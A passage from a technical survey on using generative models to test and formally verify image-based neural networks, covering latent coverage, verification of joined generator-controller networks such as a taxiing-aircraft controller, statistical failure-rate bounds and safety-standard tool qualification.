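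|---|---|---|---|
| L L L | LL | LL | LL |
| L L H | LL | LH | LH |
| H L L | HL | HL | LL |
| Different combinations | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Two-way coverage is 7/12, or 58%. All the digits are thin, which accounts for four of the five missing combinations. The fifth is a strong slant on a large digit. An H H H image would supply three of the missing combinations, and an L H L image would supply the other two. The tester can make each one by drawing a latent vector from the matching halves and decoding it, without gradients or access to the network's neurons.

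The saving grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five intervals each have about 95 trillion full combinations but only 190 × 25 = 4,750 two-way combinations, and each image covers 190 of those.

A gap in this kind of coverage is also easier to explain than an inactive neuron. A developer who learns that the tests contain no thick digits knows what to photograph, provided the latent factors have such clear meanings, which they often do not. Combinations of extreme values are more likely to decode into invalid images, as Speth and colleagues found with vectors far from the origin. A neuron can stay inactive even when the tests cover all 4,750 pairs, and full latent coverage gives no information about images that the generator cannot make or about whether the network uses the same factors as the generator.

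### Requirements, boundaries and single features

Several recent generators aim at something other than coverage. RBT4DNN (2025) generates images from written requirements, such as that the network must recognise a 7 even when it is thick and leans to the right. Unlike a newly activated neuron, a failure on one of these images shows which requirement the network violates. The tester still has to check that the images match the text.

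Mimicry searches near *decision boundaries*, where a small change to the image would change the network's prediction. This is a sensible place to look for errors, but people may also disagree about what these images show, so checking their validity and labels matters even more than usual.

Detect (January 2026) changes one semantic feature at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. If an image differs from its seed in hair colour, lighting and background, any of the three could be the cause. HyNeA (also January 2026) adapts a diffusion model to each seed image. This takes more effort per seed than generating every image from one fixed model, so it suits a tester who wants to study a few important seeds closely.

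Raw failure counts are a poor way to rank such tools. A boundary search produces images close to the network's decision boundary, so it will find many failures even in a good network, while a requirement test may find few because the network meets the requirement. The comparison has to use the same network, the same number of valid images and the same definition of a fault.

### A fair comparison

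To find out whether targeting under-covered neurons exposes more faults, a tester would run the same generator with and without neuron targets, then count the distinct faults exposed by an equal number of valid images from each run.

Images that differ more from their seeds cause more errors, whatever the reason for the difference, so a comparison with images generated without target neurons should control for distance. If a neuron search moves the latent vector by a distance of 2, the comparison images should also lie 2 away from their seeds, in random directions. It would be better to add a third group, made by the same gradient search but aimed at neurons that the test set already covers well. If this group exposes as many faults as the images aimed at under-covered neurons, the benefit comes from the search and not from the gaps in coverage.

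Two people who do not know which group each image belongs to should then check validity and labels until each group has, say, 200 valid images. Counting misclassified images would be misleading, because one group might contain 100 failures all caused by thick strokes, and another 30 failures with six different causes. The developer would learn more from the second group. The survey by Guo and colleagues reports the same problem in practice, citing a 2024 study that found existing generators produce many redundant failures from a limited range of transformations.

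Distinct faults are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. Planting faults, as in the FtGAN experiments, provides a list. With 20 faults planted in separate copies of a network, each method's score is the number of faults it exposes. A result of 12 against 8 could be chance, so the experiment needs many faults or several repetitions. For natural faults, retraining gives a rough count, because if retraining on one failure repairs another, the two probably share a cause.

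None of the studies described here meets all these conditions:

| Study | What differed between the groups | Equal numbers of valid images | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Weight of the coverage term | Equal numbers, validity not checked by people | Misclassified images |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Coverage condition on or off | No | Improvement after retraining |
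| Yang and colleagues | New neurons activated or not | No | Robustness after retraining |
| Yuan and colleagues | Coverage filter, and for one group the validity check | No | Misclassified images and wrong classes |

The detector study comes closest to testing whether higher coverage finds more faults, because it used the same alterations with and without coverage. However, it measured the benefit of retraining, not the number of different faults. It also used image transformations and an attack, not a generative model.

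A tester can run a smaller version of this comparison with little extra work, because the generate-and-filter loop already produces the second group. The tester keeps a random sample of the images that add no coverage instead of deleting them all, matches the sample to the images that do add coverage by distance from the seed, and has people check both groups. Suppose the network misclassifies 6 of 50 valid images that add coverage and 2 of 50 that do not. A difference of four images is weak evidence. If the counts are 48 of 400 and 16 of 400, the rates are unchanged, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the tester has a reason to continue targeting under-covered neurons in that network.

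## What a proof about generated images establishes

A generated test image shows how the network behaves on that one image, so a network that classifies 400 such images correctly may still fail on the next. A verification tool can prove that the network gives an acceptable answer for every image in an infinite set, as long as somebody can define the set mathematically. This is hard to do for photographs. For example, to cover the images from a taxiing aircraft's camera, a tester would have to write down which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

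A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a region of latent vectors and defining the set as all the images that the generator makes from that region.

### Joining the generator to the network

The tester feeds the output of the generator G directly into the network under test N and treats the two as one network, whose input is the latent vector z. For a chosen region Z and a property such as "the answer is *pedestrian*", the tool tries to prove:

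```
for every z in Z:   N(G(z)) has the property
```

The simplest tools use interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step of the calculation. Take the two-pixel generator from the latent-space search, G(z) = (z, 1 − z), and a network that should report which pixel is brighter. It has two ReLU neurons and answers "left" if its score is positive and "right" otherwise:

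```
h₁    = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂    = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)
score = h₁ − 0.5·h₂
```

For z between 0.6 and 1, the left pixel is always brighter by at least 0.2, so the answer should always be "left".

| | z from 0.6 to 1 | z from 0.6 to 0.8 | z from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| x₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
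| Score | −0.05 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 1 |

The lower bound over the whole region is negative, so the calculation proves nothing. The actual lowest score is 0.15, at z = 0.6. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two pixels as independent and allows for the image (1, 0.4), although the pixels from this generator always add up to 1. Halving the region shrinks the error enough to make the lower bound positive on both halves, which proves the property for every image in the region. Real tools also split regions this way, but many track how the values depend on one another too, which gives tighter bounds.

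If a tool finds a latent vector that breaks the property, it returns that vector as a counterexample. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within its time limit, the result is "unknown".

The same calculation can show that the generator cannot produce an image that covers a given neuron. In both halves, h₂ is at most 0.3, so no image from this region can cover that neuron at a threshold of 0.4. A latent-space search that fails might have succeeded from a better starting point, but this bound rules out any such image for the chosen generator and region.

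### When the proof carries over to real images

The proof holds for the generator's range, meaning the images that G makes from Z. It applies to a real image x in two cases:

1. x is in the range, so x = G(z) for some z in Z.
2. x differs from some image in the range by at most ε, and a separate robustness proof shows that the property survives any change of up to ε to that image.

A photograph will almost never match a generated image in every pixel, so the second case matters more in practice. In the example, changing each pixel by at most ε lowers the score by at most 2ε. When both neurons are on, the score equals 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.45, so darkening the left pixel by ε and brightening the right one by ε lowers the score by 0.5ε + 1.5ε. The score drops by no more than that when either neuron is off. Interval arithmetic proved that the score is at least 0.05, so the proof extends to real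 images whose pixels are all within 0.025 of a generated image. A tool that found the true minimum of 0.15 would increase that distance to 0.075.

Now suppose the camera sometimes overexposes its pictures and records (0.95, 0.7). The left pixel is brighter, but the score is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125, so the network outputs "right". The proof is still correct because the generator cannot make this image. Each pixel is off by 0.325 in the closest image it can make. A network that fails on overexposed pictures can therefore pass verification if the generator omits them.

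Unrealistic images cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If the tester extends the region down to z = 0.5, the tool finds the counterexample (0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.05. This image is not a real fault because it is uniformly grey and has no brighter pixel. Cutting the region back to z = 0.6 removes this counterexample, but the proof then covers fewer images.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) overlooks this distinction. It joins a VAE's decoder to a driving controller and claims that verifying a latent region is equivalent to verifying the corresponding images. That is true of the images the decoder generates, but for camera images, one of the two conditions still has to hold.

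An early experiment in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) shows how much the choice of generator matters. Fijalkow and Gupta joined GANs to digit classifiers and estimated by random sampling, without a proof, how often the classifier's answer matched the requested digit. One classifier scored 99.79% on real test images, 98.89% on images from a GAN trained on ordinary digits, and 92.82% on images from a GAN whose training set also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of the errors are probably false alarms, because when five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the images were unreadable or misidentified. Two GANs trained on separate halves of a larger dataset gave similar results, which suggests that chance differences between training sets matter little, but both GANs would lack any kind of image missing from the whole dataset.

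### An aircraft that steers by camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a joined network to verify a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B takes a picture, which software reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A neural network uses the reduced picture to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

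They took 10,000 pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to train a conditional GAN. Its inputs are p, θ and two latent numbers, which represent differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The joined network therefore has four inputs instead of the controller's 128 pixels.

Most verification tools could not handle the convolutional GAN, so Katz and colleagues trained two smaller, fully connected generators to replace it. They trained one as a GAN, against the original discriminator, and the other mainly to copy the convolutional GAN's images. The adversarial generator suffered from mode collapse and seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes. The copying generator produced realistic pictures, and they used it for the proof.

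They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the tool found the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions in the cell and all allowed latent vectors. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. Repeating this step gives all the cells it could ever reach, and usually some that it could not, because each step rounds outwards to whole cells. A starting cell is safe if none of the cells found from it is off the runway. If any is, the result is inconclusive.

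Katz and colleagues proved two properties for the generator's images:

- The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The inconclusive cells on the runway are mostly near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards.
- If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

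In the first attempts, latent vectors near the edge of their range often produced unrealistic images with artefacts, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8. This removes 36% of the latent square, and the proof no longer covers images made from that part. They report that the generator still matched the training pictures almost as well.

They measured that match with a form of *recall*. For each training picture oᵢ, taken at state sᵢ (its values of p and θ), a verification tool finds the closest picture that the generator can make for the same state:

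```
distance(i) = smallest ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖ over all z in Z
recall(r)   = share of training pictures with distance(i) ≤ r
```

The distance is Euclidean, so a distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from black to white or that all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. The copying generator matched the training pictures more closely overall. In its worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. The adversarial generator's worst match lacked large parts of the centre line's dashes, so a proof based on that generator could have passed a controller that misreads dashes.

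The recall measure is useful because it finds the best possible match instead of relying on random samples, but it is not enough to complete the argument. Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with pixel noise to future work, so they have no robustness proof to cover the remaining distances. Their pictures also come from one stretch of one simulated runway. Distances measured on a sample can support at most a statistical claim about other pictures, and they measured these distances on the generator's training pictures, where they are probably smaller than on new ones.

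They also simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once with X-Plane's pictures and once with generated ones, and the paths looked similar. This supports the generator but covers only nine cases.

### Lane distances

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, verified a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. Their decoder turns the car's true distance and angle into a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white picture. The network is *globally correct* with respect to the decoder if, for every distance and angle in the region, its estimate is within a set tolerance of the true distance. Because the distance is an input to the decoder, the tool has the correct answer for every picture.

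With a tolerance of 25 centimetres, they divided the region into 400 cells and obtained these results after 208 hours of computation:

| Result | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 218 | 55% |
| Counterexample found | 56 | 14% |
| Unknown | 126 | 32% |

This decoder makes only one picture for each position, so the 218 proofs do not cover a worn marker or a shadow on the road. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a latent number that controls the width of a break in the line. With a tolerance of 50 centimetres, they completed proofs for 37% of the cells and found counterexamples in 36%. The region and the network under test also changed, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

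Each counterexample is a physical position, such as close to the marker at a certain angle. Serrano and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to inspect the generated picture, but the decoder may have rendered that position badly. Since the training pictures came from the simulator AirSim, a tester could place the simulated car at the same position and check whether the network also fails on AirSim's picture.

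### More realistic counterexamples

Without a generator, a tool that searches for violations of a property usually finds images that resemble noise. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues placed a VAE's decoder in front of a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier and tested 20 properties. One property required the classifier to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it predicts "sneaker". They used three verification tools and four falsifiers, which search for violations but cannot prove that none exist.

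Realism was scored as the similarity between each counterexample and its reconstruction by a larger VAE. The median score was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Many of the counterexamples made with the decoder looked like boots, trousers or sandals. The scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because these counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images.

One tool, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the decoder in place. There were only 20 properties and each tool ran five times on each, so the 25 must include repeated runs. The decoder had two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, so it could generate only a very limited range of images. Toledo and colleagues say that such proofs need further work to show that the generator represents the real inputs faithfully.

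The size of the latent region also needs care. Toledo and colleagues let each latent number range from −3 to 3. With two numbers, this region contains 99.5% of random latent vectors, but with 100 it would contain only 76%. Its corners would then be 30 from the origin, three times the usual length of a random latent vector, and would be a likely source of false alarms.

Toledo and colleagues also tested DroNet, a network that steers a drone, with one of the falsifiers. The falsifier found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE and two with a GAN. The generators may have lowered the count by removing false alarms or by omitting pictures on which DroNet really fails, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two.

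### Longer and tighter proofs since 2024

Recent work has mostly tried to prove more about the joined network. In the taxiing study, the controller updated its steering once per second. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) found that faster updates make verification harder, because rounding errors add up over more steps. The share of cells verified as safe fell from 90% at one update per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred.

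They then assumed continuous steering and replaced the joined network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which raised the share of verified cells to 84%. But they estimated the margins from samples, and the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the margins for about 80% of the cells. In a few of the other cells, the true error exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% left 83% of the cells verified, but most of the margins remained unproved, so this figure is not yet a full guarantee.

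*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces rounding errors by joining several time steps into one large network, so the tool does not round after every step. It also introduces a test case in which a car must brake before an obstacle. The older step-by-step method could not prove any starting state safe in this test case. The new method left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided in the greyscale-image version.

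Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the cells with a method that also works backwards from the collision states to find which earlier states could lead to them. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. However, these results are for images generated by the GAN in this test case, which hardly resemble those of the simulated camera. Their structural similarity to held-out simulator images is 0.449, where 1 means identical.

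Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a better generator. Its latent numbers stand for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a tester can tell which conditions a proof covers. Similarity rose to 0.713 for grey pictures. For colour pictures, it rose from 0.489 with the earlier GAN to 0.823, and the method decided over 80% of the cells. They state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they have tested it only on simulated pictures.

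In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent vector, so their generator makes one picture per state. On four simulated control tasks, the bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Part of this gain comes from proving less, since the proof no longer covers different pictures of the same state.

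Geng and colleagues' training method may be more useful than the narrower bounds. It penalises the generator when the controller reacts differently to a generated picture and to the recorded one. For a proof about steering or braking, two pictures are interchangeable if they lead to the same action, however much their pixels differ. A tester could therefore express the second condition for carrying a proof over as a limit on the difference in actions, and prove that the system stays safe for any difference within it. Geng and colleagues measured the average difference but did not prove a limit. They also warn that too strong a penalty makes the generator fit the controller instead of the camera.

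All these proofs involve small images. The braking images are 32 by 32 pixels, and those of Geng and colleagues are 96 by 96. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still uses 8 by 16, with a small generator trained to copy a larger one. The ImageNet classifiers in the coverage studies take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

A proof about a controller also depends on the generator drawing the right state. If a tester requests an obstacle 20 metres away and the generator draws one at 30, the proof links the controller's reaction to the wrong distance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that addresses this by joining the generator to a discriminator that estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tool must prove that the estimate stays close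 to the requested distance for every latent vector in a small region. But the discriminator is also a trained network, so the proof establishes only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the same picture.

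## What checks the generator needs for each use

Whether the generator itself needs checking depends on what the tester concludes from its images. To report one misclassified stop sign, the tester only needs that image to be valid and correctly labelled. Concluding that the network rarely fails on the road also requires that the generator has not left out any important kind of image.

| Claim | What the tester must show about the generator |
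|---|---|
| The network has this fault | Nothing, if people check the failing image |
| The tests cover enough of the network | What share of the counted images is valid |
| The network rarely fails in use | That its images match the *operating distribution*, meaning the real images the network will meet and how often it will meet them |
| The network never fails on a defined set of images | That the set contains, or comes close to, every real image the network will meet |

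### Finding faults

People can check each failing image on its own, so a poor generator wastes time but does not lead to a false claim. If they reject 90 of 100 failing images as unreadable, the other ten still show faults. A developer who doubts that a camera would ever record such an image can try to photograph something similar.

The generator matters more if the tester reports that the search found no faults. A generator that can't generate snow won't expose a fault that only snow triggers, and checking the images it did make won't reveal the omission.

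### Claiming adequate coverage

The coverage figure is sound if people have accepted as valid at least one image for every neuron counted as covered. If they have checked only a sample of the images, the tester needs to estimate how many of those neurons have no valid image.

Suppose 20% of the images are invalid, independently of one another, and the tester keeps m images for each newly covered neuron. The share of these neurons with at least one valid image is 1 − 0.2ᵐ, which is 80% for one image, 96% for two and 99.2% for three. Keeping more images helps much less if they share a flaw. For example, if a neuron responds to a grid pattern left by the generator, all three of its images may be invalid.

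The sample that people check must come from the images that add coverage, because these may be invalid more often than the rest. If people accept 80 of 100 sampled images, the true acceptance rate for all images that add coverage could plausibly be from 71% to 87%.

Using the generator to decide which neurons to count can also inflate coverage. Suppose the tests cover 80 of 100 neurons, and the tester excludes 15 of the others as unreachable because the generator never activated them. Coverage rises from 80% to 94% (80 of 85) with no new images. Only a proof that no input can activate a neuron justifies excluding it.

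### Claiming a low failure rate

Suppose the tester draws 300 independent latent vectors, people confirm that the images are valid and correctly labelled, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If its failure rate on such images is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
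p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099
```

The failure rate on generated images is therefore at most about 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

To extend the result to real images, the tester needs to know how far the two distributions differ. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of images. The images on which the network fails are one such set, so:

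```
real failure rate  ≤  failure rate on generated images + total variation distance
                   ≤  0.01 + 0.05  =  0.06
```

The real rate can actually reach this limit. In the following example, the distance is half the sum of the differences, or 5%:

| Condition | Generated images | Real images | Difference | Network fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 75% | 72% | 3% | none |
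| Rain | 20% | 18% | 2% | none |
| Night | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1 in 5 |
| Snow | 0% | 5% | 5% | all |

The network fails on 1% of the generated images, and all of these failures are night scenes. On real images it also fails whenever there is snow, so its failure rate is 6%.

Generating more images would reduce only the first term. With 30,000 images and no failures, the limit on the failure rate falls to 0.01% for generated images but is still 5.01% for real ones. Safety targets are often much lower than that. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the limits that an international standard for electrical equipment sets for parts used only occasionally. They range from one failure in ten uses at the lowest safety level to one in 10,000 at the highest. To support the strictest target, the generator would have to match the operating distribution to within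 0.0001.

The distance of 0.05 is an assumption, and it is hard to establish for images. The distance is usually close to 1 when measured on exact pixel values, because a photograph almost never matches a generated image in every pixel. Comparing four conditions instead of pixels, as in the table, avoids this problem but requires also assuming that the network fails equally often on real and generated images of the same condition.

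One practical check is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. If d is 0.05, no classifier can be right more than 52.5% of the time. If a classifier reaches 60% on new images, d is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. A classifier that does no better than chance is only weak evidence that d is small, because another classifier might do better.

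The tester can give this classifier the activations of a late layer of the network under test instead of the pixels. The network computes its answer from those activations alone, so a difference between images that doesn't change them can't change the answer. The comparison must also include the correct label, since a failure is a mismatch between answer and label.

### Why steered images give no failure rate

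Images steered towards chosen neurons are not independent draws from the generator, so even the 1% limit doesn't apply to them. Suppose 2% of a generator's digits have thick strokes, and the network fails on half of these and on nothing else. Its failure rate on ordinary generated digits is then 1%. If the tester steers the search towards a neuron that responds to thick strokes, the network will fail on about half of the images. Steering towards a neuron that responds to thin strokes might produce 300 images without a failure. The tester can't infer much from either result about how the network performs on the generator's ordinary images, let alone real ones.

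Goldman and Tsotsos make a similar argument about test sets that people collect by hand or from the internet. They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of an accuracy estimate:

```
MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²
```

Here N is the number of images the network could meet, n is the number tested, and ρ is the correlation between an image being selected and the network classifying it correctly. σ² is the variance of correctness, which is at most 1/4. If the tester samples half of all images, E[ρ²] is 0.01 and σ² is 1/4, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is a root-mean-square error of 5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would have the same error.

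Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that staying within 5 points requires at least half of all possible images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ out of 10²⁰. This conclusion is too strong because it assumes the correlation stays at 0.1 however small the sample is. Their upper limit for E[ρ²] is n/(N − n), which for 300 images out of 10²⁰ is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, far below the 0.01 that a correlation of 0.1 would give. Their worst case, where E[ρ²] is at its upper limit, is more instructive. The sample size then cancels out and the error can be as large as σ², so testing more images doesn't guarantee a better estimate if nothing is known about how the selection relates to failures.

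Weighting can sometimes correct an unbalanced sample. If the failure rates are 0.5% on clear days, 2% in rain and 6% at night, and these conditions make up 70%, 20% and 10% of real driving, the weighted rate is 0.35 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.35%. But this needs reliable figures for how common each condition is, and a representative sample within each condition. Steering the generator makes the sample unrepresentative, because a search for images that activate one neuron can favour easy or difficult night scenes.

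The simplest solution is to keep two sets of images. The tester uses the steered images to look for faults, and estimates the failure rate from images generated from 300 fresh latent vectors, drawn without a search or coverage filter.

### Claiming a proof for real images

A proof over the generator's range needs evidence that the range leaves out nothing important. One source is the recall measure that Katz and colleagues used, which finds the closest generated match for each real picture. Suppose a tester applies it to 300 new, independently chosen pictures, and each has a match within a distance ε that has the same correct answer. If a robustness proof also covers changes of up to ε, then by the earlier calculation, at most about 1% of real pictures lie outside the proof, with 95% confidence.

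But if the network classified those 300 pictures correctly, the tester could claim the same 1% without a generator or a proof. The proof supports a stronger claim if the distance check can use many more pictures than people can label. This is possible if ε is so small that two pictures within that distance must show the same thing. The tester could then check 30,000 unlabelled pictures and reduce the limit to 0.01%. The pictures would have to be independent, so the tester couldn't use consecutive frames from one drive.

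A proof can also cover a whole sequence of actions, such as an aircraft returning to the centre line within 16 seconds. If the aircraft's controller uses one picture per second and 1% of pictures lie outside the range the proof covers, up to 16% of such sequences could include at least one of those pictures. The range therefore has to be much more complete for a claim about sequences than for one about single pictures.

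### How safety standards classify the generator

Safety engineers already must decide how far to trust compilers, code generators and test programs. *Tool qualification* is the evidence a standard requires before they may rely on a tool's output without checking it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers tool qualification in clause 11 of part 8. *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, by itemis, notes that this clause also applies to test and analysis tools.

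The engineer first assesses the *tool impact*. According to a summary by Siemens, a company that sells chip-design tools, it is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The engineer then assesses how likely it is that somebody would prevent or detect a malfunction of the tool. This *tool error detection* is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower. Together they give the tool confidence level:

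| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 both require it.

A generator's classification depends on its use. If it only adds images to an already complete test plan, an engineer can argue for TI1, because nobody relies on it to find faults. If its images count towards required coverage, the impact is TI2. People who check every counted image will probably notice an invalid one, which supports TD1 and therefore TCL1. When the images support a failure rate or a proof, the dangerous error is that the generator leaves out some kind of image. People can't detect this by looking at the output, so without a comparison with real images the generator belongs in TD3 and TCL3.

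Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, similarly distinguished missed violations from false alarms when they qualified a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a system for violations of a rule. They used it on the logic that switches a BMW driving system to its backup channel. They considered a missed violation critical because the fault could stay in the product, while a false alarm only meant more work. For a test generator, failing to produce a kind of image corresponds to a missed violation, and producing an invalid image corresponds to a false alarm.

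Schmid and colleagues qualified their tool by planting failures in the system's model and checking that the tool found them. They also limited who could use it. A tester could qualify a generator with planted faults in the same way. Goldman and Tsotsos object that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A model checker searches for planted and natural violations in the same way, but a generator may easily draw the thick strokes that trigger a planted fault and never draw the unusual background that triggers a natural one.

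Aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330, and Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* lists its five qualification levels. The software standard DO-178C assigns the level according to how critical the software is and what a tool error could do. A tool that could insert an error into the flight software needs stricter qualification than one that could only fail to detect an error. A test-image generator can only fail to detect errors, unless developers also retrain the network on its images. The requirements can also rise if a project uses the tool's results to justify skipping another check, such as when generated images replace test flights.

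Under both standards, an engineer can either check the tool's output by hand or qualify the tool, as Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*. The tool's user is responsible for qualification, which applies only to a specific application. According to Tietz and colleagues, a tool can be qualified only if the same input always produces the same output. A tester can largely achieve this by fixing the generator's weights and software version and saving every latent vector. An online service that changes its model without notice would not meet this condition.

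These rules cover errors in tools, not whether a set of images represents real driving or flying conditions. A tester seeking approval can look for requirements on the data itself in the current editions of the relevant documents. For road vehicles, this is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence. For aviation, these are the machine-learning guidance from the European regulator EASA and the joint SAE/EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

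### A learned checker for a learned generator

Many automatic checks on a generator are themselves trained networks. For example, a VAE may check whether an image is valid, and a discriminator may check whether it shows the requested distance. These networks can also make mistakes, so they seem to need checks of their own, and so on indefinitely.

People can check each image instead of checking the generator, so no further learned checker is needed. This works for finding faults and measuring coverage, but not for estimating a failure rate or supporting a proof, because people can't inspect the images that the generator failed to make.

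Another option is to use a second, independent generator or checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of the invalid images and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those images get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 20% still do. Both checks in Riccio and Tonella's study missed the same invalid images from generative models. Using a different architecture probably won't make a checker independent if both models learned from the same pictures.

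The remaining reply is to compare generated images with real ones. This also ends the regress, because a camera is not a trained model, but only for conditions in which someone has taken pictures. These pictures must be collected carefully. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, this set can serve as a random sample for that hospital, but using it for other hospitals requires a further assumption.

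Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose two such comparisons for a driverless regional train. The network under test marks the pixels that show the track. The first comparison limits the difference between its average performance on real and synthetic images, measured by intersection over union. The second limits the difference between the distributions of its activations on the two sets:

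```
|performance(real) − performance(synthetic)|   ≤  ε₁
distance(activations(real), activations(synthetic))  ≤  ε₂
```

Schnitzer and colleagues add the second condition because the first depends heavily on which images the tester chooses. Averages can also hide opposite errors. A network might score 0.9 in daylight and 0.5 in tunnels on real images, and the reverse on synthetic ones. If each set has equal numbers of daylight and tunnel images, both averages are 0.7. They therefore say the two sets should contain similar proportions of weather conditions, objects and so on.

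Schnitzer and colleagues leave both limits to a team of safety, AI and railway experts and report no measurements, so it is unclear how well a generator would do. They also point out that real pictures of railway accidents are scarce. Testers therefore most need synthetic images of accidents, but have few real pictures to compare them with. A good match on ordinary scenes does not show that the generator draws accidents correctly.

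A coverage tester should run the activation comparison on the generator's ordinary images. Steered images are meant to produce unusual activations, so they would probably fail the comparison even if the generator were perfect.

### Safety-aware fidelity

A generated image can differ from a photograph in ways that don't matter for safety. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) therefore compares the network's safety-relevant outputs instead of the pixels. The method starts with a scenario description, such as "one car nearby, one car far away, rain". A synthetic image has *safety-aware fidelity* if at least one real image of the same scenario leads the network to the same outputs for the objects that matter. If only the nearby car matters for emergency braking, a badly drawn distant car is acceptable.

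One test used 90 pictures from KITTI, a collection of real driving scenes, and three object detectors. For each picture, the researchers made one version in the style of the driving simulator CARLA and two with ControlNet, which redrew the scene from its edges or from a depth map. They counted every large object that a detector found in only one of the two pictures being compared, and ignored small objects as too distant to matter.

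Suppose a real picture shows six nearby cars and the detector misses two. In the synthetic version, it finds those two but misses one of the other four. This gives three inconsistencies, even though the number of missed cars differs by only one. Finding two cars only in the synthetic picture is the more dangerous kind of inconsistency, because a test with that picture would not reveal that the detector misses them on the road.

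Cheng and colleagues then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic pictures and looked for the settings with the fewest inconsistencies. The table gives the totals for the best and worst settings:

| Detector | CARLA style | From edges | From depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
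| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

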